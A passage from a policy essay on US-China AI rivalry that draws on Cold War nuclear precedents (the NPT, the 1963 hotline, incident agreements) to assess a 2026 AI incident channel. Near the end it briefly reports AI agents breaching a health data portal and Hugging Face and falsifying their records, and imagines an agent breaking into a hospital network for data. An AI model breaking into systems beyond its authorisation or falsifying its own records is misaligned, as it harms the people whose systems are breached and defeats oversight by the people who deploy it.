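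More elaborate models of AI competition give similar results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side chooses to sabotage the other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry more dangerous. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root includes growing risks that threaten both sides, such as misuse.

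*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, from the American policy institute RAND, models a longer game. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it complies, races openly or cheats in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the prospect of detection can deter a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. Even that prospect loses force once AGI seems so close that no time remains to punish a cheat. Models like these can show what rivals would have to believe before they restrained themselves, but not whether governments believe it, and nobody has measured q.

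### Why both superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the clearest Cold War case of a shared interest producing a lasting agreement. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, gave Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years, including Sweden, Japan, India and Germany. McNamara expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five, after which many more countries could follow. China, also on the list, tested its first bomb in October 1964.

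Washington did not want to be drawn into nuclear wars started by its allies. Moscow was worried about West Germany in particular. The war with Germany had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and West Germany was now a rich industrial state inside NATO, the Western military alliance. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of NATO ships with multinational crews and nuclear missiles. American officials hoped the fleet would satisfy the West Germans without their getting a bomb of their own. Soviet officials saw it as a first step towards a German bomb and refused any treaty that would permit the fleet.

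Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. President Johnson let the fleet proposal lapse, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had found wording both could accept. It barred nuclear states from handing over their weapons, or control of them, to anyone else, but let the United States keep its own weapons in Europe as long as Americans controlled them. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

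Under the NPT, the superpowers gave up little. Each promised not to give nuclear weapons to its allies, which neither much wanted to do, and got the same promise from the other. Both could keep building nuclear weapons for themselves. Most of the restraint fell on states that had no part in settling the central terms, which Washington and Moscow worked out between them. The NPT is therefore a good precedent for two leading powers that want to keep a dangerous technology from others, but a poor one if they are trying to limit each other.

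### What the other states received

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear states also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but the treaty set no deadline. It would last 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it, so joining was not yet a permanent commitment.

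Each member also gained its neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, which for many probably mattered more than the reactors. A state that feared a regional arms race could forgo the weapons at less risk if its neighbours did too.

Allies received protection that was not written into the treaty. Robichaud describes a transaction in which a country had to give up its nuclear ambitions to be protected by NATO or the Soviet Union. The American side offered guarantees, while Moscow suppressed such ambitions among its allies. The historian Jonathan Hunt, whose archival work Robichaud cites, found further bargains within the alliances that held back regional powers. The treaty's text therefore shows only part of what the superpowers gave, and an AI agreement copied from it would leave out much of what made states sign.

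Complaints of inequality began before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished. The treaty recognises as nuclear states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, which permanently divides its members into two classes. India objected that the treaty would stop new countries from getting weapons while letting existing arsenals grow, and its officials later called this "nuclear apartheid". West Germany, Italy and Japan feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967, the United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspection.

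The disarmament promise caused the most resentment. According to Asterisk, the superpowers still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the treaty at first. Several of them had weapons programmes, so the treaty did not initially bind many of the states that mattered most.

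Despite its unequal terms, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew from 46 member states to 91 by 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test had alarmed governments, and membership later became almost universal. States seem to have put up with the inequality because they expected to be safer under the treaty.

An AI agreement among the leading powers would raise the same complaint. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, offers a comparable exchange. Participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and together restrict the supply of key inputs to states that stayed out. Whether other states accepted would depend on what form those benefits took, since access to a model that its owner can switch off is worth less to a government than a reactor on its own soil.

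### Did mutual vulnerability have to come first?

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT was not possible until the rival powers were mutually vulnerable. They base this on a contrast with 1946, when, according to Hatz's account of their view, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They conclude that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from collective restraint.

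Rivals plausibly have more reason to agree on limits when neither is far ahead. A state that is far ahead can hope to win outright, so it has little reason to accept them. Once both sides know they could not escape retaliation, neither can expect to win a nuclear war. The remaining dangers, such as an accident or a war that a third country starts, are closer to being shared.

The dates fit too. When the Geneva talks began in 1965, Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had hundreds of them in protected silos.

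But other things changed in those years. China tested a bomb, reactors spread, and Washington dropped the plan that had most alarmed Moscow. Any of these could help explain why the two governments signed in 1968 rather than in 1960.

Some American and Soviet efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also began before the two countries were vulnerable to each other. In 1946, when no country could strike the United States with a nuclear weapon, Congress barred the government from sharing bomb secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first one. The Soviet Union stopped helping China's bomb programme in 1959, when it was still far behind the United States in its ability to deliver warheads. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty against further spread. Evidently, a nuclear power can want to keep all other countries from having the bomb even when it does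 not feel vulnerable to its main rival.

Vulnerability does not guarantee cooperation either. India and Pakistan have been able to devastate each other's cities since about the end of the 1990s but have agreed to no limits on their arsenals. The United States and Russia remain as vulnerable to each other as ever, yet the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing competition is eroding the great-power cooperation that supported the non-proliferation system.

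Governments can also be vulnerable without admitting it. Almost six decades after China's first nuclear test, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) was still arguing, against considerable opposition, that the United States should declare that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. A government that has not accepted its vulnerability may keep trying to escape it, through missile defences or better means of finding the other side's missiles.

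The claim is more convincing for limits on the rivals themselves. By the time the superpowers capped their long-range missiles in SALT I, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Even the INF Treaty fits this pattern, because both sides kept other missiles that could hit many of the same targets. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation, combined with norms about use, the only multilateral arrangement for such technologies with a strong precedent.

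So vulnerability was probably not necessary for a shared interest in keeping the bomb from others, but it may well have been necessary before the superpowers would limit the forces they relied on most. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which Boudreaux and Edward Geist, two of the RAND researchers behind the original argument, later co-wrote, treats enough stability among competitors as a precondition for anything more ambitious. If that is right, founding a body early would not supply the missing stability, though regular contact inside one might help governments agree on what stability means.

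### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivals may also share an interest in each other's competence. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had a reason to want Soviet weapons to be hard to fire by mistake. That reason was not always enough. Ding's cases, which Hatz reviews, include failures as well as successes.

The best-known case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the idea. It was simple enough to explain in conversation, and Soviet engineers could build their own version without showing anyone a warhead. Helping Russia guard and account for its nuclear material in the 1990s was much harder because American specialists had to work with Russians at sensitive sites. Both governments allowed this at a time when relations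 were unusually good and scientists on each side had come to know one another.

By contrast, American cooperation with China has broken down twice. The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Contact later resumed on civilian matters, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Both sides still have an interest in cooperating, because an accident would be as bad for them now as it would have been in 2016.

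The trust that Ding found necessary for complex safety technologies may be even scarcer in AI, where safety and capability are hard to separate. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. It also concludes from the case of the locks that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

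The researchers who modelled restraint between AGI rivals give advice closer to the opposite. They think a state should consider giving its rival technical help with overseeing its own industry, because the feasibility of an agreement is limited by how burdensome the more reluctant side finds transparency. The two recommendations are compatible if the help covers record-keeping and data-centre security but not how to train a model. Each government would still have to let the other's specialists advise on systems it would rather keep private.

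### The United States and China in late 2026

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) treats this as a modest foundation for further talks. The agreement is some evidence of a shared interest, but not strong evidence, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and each has good reason to keep humans in charge whatever the other does. A government would have reason to break the promise only if it came to fear that an attack might kill its leaders before they could respond. That fear led the Soviet Union to build a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation in the 1980s.

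It is also unclear whether the two sides mean the same thing by "meaningful human control". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a common definition, because without one each country could use the term to justify a different degree of autonomy. Lora Saalman, a researcher at a Stockholm peace institute, regards the 2024 principle as an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into systems connected with nuclear weapons.

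Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at their third meeting of the year. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in a written statement.

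Their September meeting had already produced a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements do not limit anyone's AI and include no way to check compliance.

The evidence of a common interest is better where the danger comes from a third party. Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that, before the leaders' meeting in May 2026, American treasury officials named threats from non-state actors as a subject for cooperation. A terrorist group that used AI to make a biological weapon would threaten both countries, and neither would fall behind the other by making that harder. This is close to the logic of the NPT. But the American and Soviet governments controlled the materials they were trying to withhold, whereas Chinese companies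 publish some of the world's best models for anyone to download. Keeping powerful models from third parties would require Beijing to restrain a successful export, so China would have to give up more than the United States.

Other evidence points towards competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bloomberg reported that on the day of the meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

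The chip rules are weaker evidence against a shared interest than they may seem. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, even while signing arms control treaties. But the rules also show that Washington wants to stay ahead, which makes Beijing less likely to believe that a proposed limit is about safety. George Chen, a Washington consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two governments may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade.

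Sceptics in each country suspect that restraint would favour the other. Chinese sceptics worry that slowing down now would preserve an American lead, much as Moscow thought the Baruch Plan would. In the United States, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. The institute presents China's intention to cheat as fact, but supports the claim by analogy with German and Soviet behaviour.

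Both suspicions could nevertheless be correct. A freeze would favour the country in front if everyone obeyed it, and whichever side broke it if only one did. Better verification would ease the American worry about cheating but not the Chinese worry about the terms. An agreement would have to let China catch up in some respects, or limit something other than the overall level of capability.

Each side can cite measurements of the gap to support its view. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but it indicates how far apart the hardware is. China has plenty of electricity but makes far fewer advanced chips. The gap in models is much smaller. The best Chinese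 models that anyone can download are only some months behind the leading American ones, though American companies also hold stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders cannot measure the full gap.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that two rivals might accept limited monitoring if neither can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A rival that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to take part. The US lead in models is only a few months, which looks temporary and should make Washington more interested in getting warning of what Beijing is doing. Its longer lead in chips has the opposite effect, because it encourages the hope of stretching those months into years.

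### Does AI's strategic value level off?

Once a state has a few hundred nuclear warheads that would survive any attack and could destroy the attacker, another thousand add little. This allowed each superpower to accept rough equality in numbers without feeling that it had lost. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is different because its strategic value is continuous, whereas acquiring a first nuclear weapon changes a state's position at once. A somewhat better model is somewhat better at intelligence analysis, cyberattack, weapons design and ordinary business, with no obvious point at which a government would have enough.

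The contrast is real but slightly overstated. The superpowers kept building weapons for years after they could destroy each other, so the diminishing value of extra weapons slowed them less than the theory predicts. That value also levelled off partly because of how they based their weapons. In the 1950s, bombers parked on runways gave the other side a reason to strike first, and retaliation became dependable only with missiles in silos and submarines.

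RAND's proposal for an "AGI Rideout" applies this experience to AI. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. If that worked, a rival's lead would be worth less, even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, would instead rely on the threat of sabotage. Each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, which might deter both from a bid for dominance. The two powers would be mutually vulnerable, but each would have to judge from outside when the other's project had become dangerous enough to attack.

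The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that existing nuclear weapons may limit what an AI lead can achieve. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, without a rehearsal, while the defender used decoys, moved its forces unpredictably and kept key systems off networks. Fearon thinks that AGI would neither make such a strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against retaliation. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Discussions of AGI conquest usually leave out nuclear deterrence, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

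In the two-player example, this lowers the prize for racing alone and so makes restraint easier to sustain. But the limit applies mostly to conquest. A lead could still bring wealth, better espionage and influence over other countries, and a government might race for those. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that beliefs also matter. If leaders think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, they may attack first, even when experts like Fearon are right that no such ability is coming.

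The main uncertainty is whether a lead in AI compounds. If better models let their owner build the next ones much faster, a lead of a few months could grow until the follower can't catch up, and the leader would have little to gain from stopping. Mutual restraint looks most attractive if followers keep catching up, because each side then bears the burden of racing without getting far ahead.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in that collection, suggest an aim that does not depend on the answer. They expect ordinary arms control to fail because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic as well as military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable marks. Rivals could keep competing and still prefer such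 standards to guessing which of each other's systems are weapons.

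## Crisis communication between rivals

Even if rivals agree on ways to recognise each other's military AI, they will sometimes mistake an accident for an attack. They can correct the mistake through a crisis communication channel, which is a link for urgent messages with staff and procedures assigned in advance.

A crisis channel needs five things to work. The first two are a link that will keep running in a crisis and staff at both ends who can monitor it around the clock and translate messages. The two sides also need a shared idea of when to use it. Whoever receives a message needs the authority to answer, or a fast route to someone who has it. Finally, the receiving government has to be willing to answer. Money and engineering can supply the link and the staff, but willingness depends on whether a government expects to gain by talking.

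Crisis communication channels are easier to agree on than arms control, which limits what each side may build or deploy. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, did not require either side to give up missiles it might need in a war. But channels also do less than arms control. They cannot stop a government that means to attack, and a rival can use them to lie.

### The slow messages of October 1962

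During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained by letter while their forces prepared for war. A message between the two capitals could take up to 12 hours to arrive, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which proposed a way to end the crisis, took almost that long. Soviet officials handed it to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections.

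The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a commercial telegraph company to send its cables, which a messenger came to collect. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the first letter, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that made a harder demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Because radio was faster than the telegraph, Khrushchev also used it the next day to announce that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

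A faster link would not have reconciled Khrushchev's two letters, but it might have helped with another event of 27 October, when an American U-2 spy plane got lost and flew over the Soviet Far East. Khrushchev complained that his side could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy apologised by letter a day later, but while the plane was in Soviet airspace he had no quick way to tell Khrushchev that the pilot was lost.

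### The hotline agreement of 1963

The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* traces it through several years of disarmament talks. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a 1958 conference of experts on the subject was inconclusive. The United States included better communication between leaders in a draft treaty on general disarmament in April 1962, and the Soviet Union did the same in its own draft that July. The Soviet version could not go ahead until the two sides had agreed on the rest of the Soviet programme.

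On 12 December 1962, six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States suggested that it and the Soviet Union could adopt measures such as a direct communications link separately from general disarmament. They signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June 1963. The crisis made the hotline urgent, but separating it from general disarmament also mattered, because general disarmament never happened. States likewise need not wait for a treaty or a governance body before setting up a channel for AI incidents.

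The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep their part of the hotline working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to their head of government. An annex set out the route, the equipment and the division of costs. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and there was no red telephone of the kind shown in films. The governments chose text because a leader could read a message carefully before replying, while a conversation would have depended on hurried interpreting.

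The United States and the Soviet Union also chose not to list the occasions for using the link. The American paper of December 1962 called such a list neither necessary nor desirable. It suggested keeping the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but said other uses would do no harm. This was sensible for a link between heads of government, because their advisers would recognise an emergency without a list, and a list would have made a leader hesitate over a danger it left out.

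### What the superpowers used it for

Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a full list of the times their hotline was used, and accounts disagree about when its use began. The Arms Control Association says the United States first used it when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, while Smithsonian Magazine dates the first use to 1967.

The best-documented use of the hotline was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged almost two dozen messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet ships nearby could have taken these for the start of an American intervention. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to tell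 others who needed to know. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Two days later, Kosygin threatened military action over the hotline if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

Washington and Moscow used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. But neither side was obliged to use it, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent the most alarming message of the war through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to Egypt without the United States. The United States put its forces on higher alert before it replied.

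Washington and Moscow later used the hotline during crises including the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The messages' effect is hard to judge because, as Ruhl points out, governments classify most of their crisis communications and nobody can rerun history without the hotline. The case that it helped is strongest for messages like Johnson's about the *Liberty*, in which one side explained a movement that the other could see but might misunderstand.

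The two governments kept improving the link. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which entered service in January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and drawings, and the two sides updated the agreement in 1988. Operators still test the connection every hour.

### Accidents, warships and routine notices

The superpowers signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971, the same day as the satellite agreement. Unlike the hotline memorandum, it named particular events. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Each would give advance notice of missile launches that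 went beyond its own territory towards the other. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

The duty to report fell on whoever noticed the problem, including the side at fault. This was useful because the people who first see an accident are usually radar operators or base commanders, who can use a written list of events to report to decide when to alert a superior. Ruhl has proposed a similar agreement for AI incidents, which might also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Those notices would reveal much more than accident reports do, so governments would probably resist them more.

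Captains at sea needed a faster way to communicate than messages between capitals. In May 1967, two Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, not to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and to use agreed signals to explain their manoeuvres. It did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. The navies sent complaints through their attachés, and their admirals met every year to review them, with little publicity.

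American naval officers later credited the agreement with a large fall in dangerous encounters, though they had no comparison group, and relations between the two countries improved in the same years. The agreement also did little to help when the two governments disagreed about where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters that Moscow claimed, under a right of passage that Moscow did not accept.

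The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988 to handle routine communication. Staff in Washington and Moscow exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as the missile launch warnings agreed in 1988. The hotline remained a separate channel for heads of government.

No public count exists for the centres' Cold War traffic, but American officials counted more than 25,000 notifications under a later treaty on strategic weapons, New START, between 2011 and early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. The centres stayed open. In November 2024, when relations were worse than at any time since the Cold War, Russia used them to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. Routine notices are easier to send when relations are bad, because nobody has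 to decide whether sending one would look weak.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists what happened when Americans tried to reach Beijing in a crisis.

In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Clinton's call. In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into its airspace, and the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

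These failures had different causes. In 1999 the presidential link was less than a year old, and the Chinese president had the authority to talk but did not want to. In 2001 the ambassador was telephoning a ministry whose officials probably had no authority to say anything until their leaders had decided on a position. In 2023 the governments also disagreed about whether the situation called for using the defence link. American officials thought it existed for exactly this sort of event, while the Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

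The United States complains that China negotiates these links and then ignores them when they are needed. One reason is that many Chinese officials regard a crisis link as a seatbelt for a speeding driver. If the United States knows it can telephone after a collision, it can fly more surveillance missions near China at less risk, and China would prefer the missions to stop. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick, reassuring conversation would waste.

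China has other reasons to be wary of crisis links. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, and that the weaker side in an unequal pair cannot safely be as open. Information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Beijing also thinks that links distract from what it sees as the cause of the trouble, American refusal to respect its political system and core interests.

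The seatbelt argument is stronger than American officials tend to admit. A link makes risky behaviour safer, and the United States, which is asking for the link, does most of the close surveillance. The Soviet Union had less reason to object because its own ships and aircraft shadowed American forces around the world.

China does sometimes answer. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officers feared that President Trump might order an attack before the election. The Pentagon learned of this fear through unofficial meetings between retired officers and experts, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. The simplest explanation for the difference between 2020 and 2023 is that China wanted the information in 2020. After the balloon incident, and after the Belgrade bombing, the caller mainly wanted to calm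 things down, and China had a grievance that it was not ready to drop.

The sample is small and probably skewed, since officials are more likely to complain publicly about an unanswered call than to describe an answered one. North Korea, like China, has used silence in this way. According to the Arms Control Association, it stopped answering calls from South Korea in February 2016 and did not resume until January 2018.

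Freeman and McFarland recommend regular low-profile meetings and unofficial contacts that are less likely to be suspended in a dispute. They also take up Ruhl's idea of a text link that lets the receiving side confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm receipt without committing the leadership to anything.

### The AI incident channel of September 2026

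By 21 September 2026, the United States was proposing a system of alerts with China for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up a communication channel. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". They also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

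A week later, Treasury Secretary Bessent still planned to propose the notification process and thought Beijing would accept it, according to an interview that Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

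The leaders met again in Shenzhen two days later. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue, but it is unclear whether that round took place. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on a speech of 5 December, says neither government had announced whether the channel was operating.

| Need | Hotline of 1963 | AI incident channel, early December 2026 |
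|---|---|---|
| Link | Telegraph circuit with a radio backup | Agreed in principle; no announcement that it is running |
| Staff | Operators and translators at both ends | Not public |
| Occasion | Emergencies, deliberately undefined | "Incidents", so far undefined |
| Authority to answer | Heads of government | Not public |
| Willingness to answer | Evident from use in 1967 and after | Untested |

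The lack of an agreed definition of an incident matters more for AI than it did for the 1963 hotline. An AI alert will usually start with an engineer at a company or an analyst at a government agency, who needs a rule for when to pass it on, so the 1971 accidents agreement is the better model. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American public broadcaster, gave narrower answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm.

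A low threshold such as Triolo's would produce many alerts, most of them trivial, but it would give the staff practice. Under Chan's higher threshold, the first message might not come for months, and it would arrive during an emergency. The record of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers supports a low threshold, provided that minor notices go to technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

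It is also unclear which officials would handle an alert. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Both men can reach their presidents, but neither runs an agency that investigates cyberattacks. A dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI, while in Washington several agencies share it, according to The Straits Times.

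Some signs suggest that Beijing is willing. In the interview that Brown reported, Bessent said that a Chinese model, Kimi, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and that this had helped make the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was, though this is an American official's view of Chinese thinking. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November the American side was holding it up because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

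Meanwhile the two militaries continued to meet. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers held safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings probably offer little reassurance, given Freeman and McFarland's finding that China often negotiates communication links to repair relations after a crisis and then leaves them unused in the next one.

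In September, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for what a military version should cover, through a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks, and wants a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A hotline is too slow to interrupt an exchange between machines, but it could stop the people in charge from escalating afterwards. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

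### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an autonomous agent run by an American company is looking for data to complete a task and breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu at two in the morning. Doctors lose access to patient records. Australia has already reported a similar incident on a smaller scale, in which it said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

The hospital will probably be the first to know that something is wrong, but not why. Within hours, Chinese investigators may trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States, but they might find the same thing if an American intelligence agency were responsible. The company may or may not notice the intrusion in its own records, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. The American government may be the last to know unless the company has to report such incidents. Triolo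 says that both countries would need domestic reporting rules before an alert system could work.

If the company wrote directly to the hospital, a night-shift administrator would have little reason to believe the message and some reason to fear answering it. The warning should therefore go early, from government to government. If American officials wait until they are certain, Beijing will already have an explanation from its own investigators. The first message could give the time the activity began and the addresses it came from, and state that the company has been told to stop the agent and that the investigation is continuing. Jiang's proposal allows for this, since a government could report an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" is the safest description in the first hour, because a government that says "accident" and then has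 to correct itself will be harder to believe next time.

The Chinese side needs enough detail to remove the agent and restore the records, including the accounts it used, the files it changed and any programs it left behind. Washington would want to withhold how the model works and perhaps the software flaw that let the agent in. If the flaw is unknown to others, describing it would help the hospital but would also give the Chinese government a way into every other network that has it. One compromise is to tell the software's maker at once and give China instructions for blocking the attack, although skilled analysts could often work out the flaw from the instructions.

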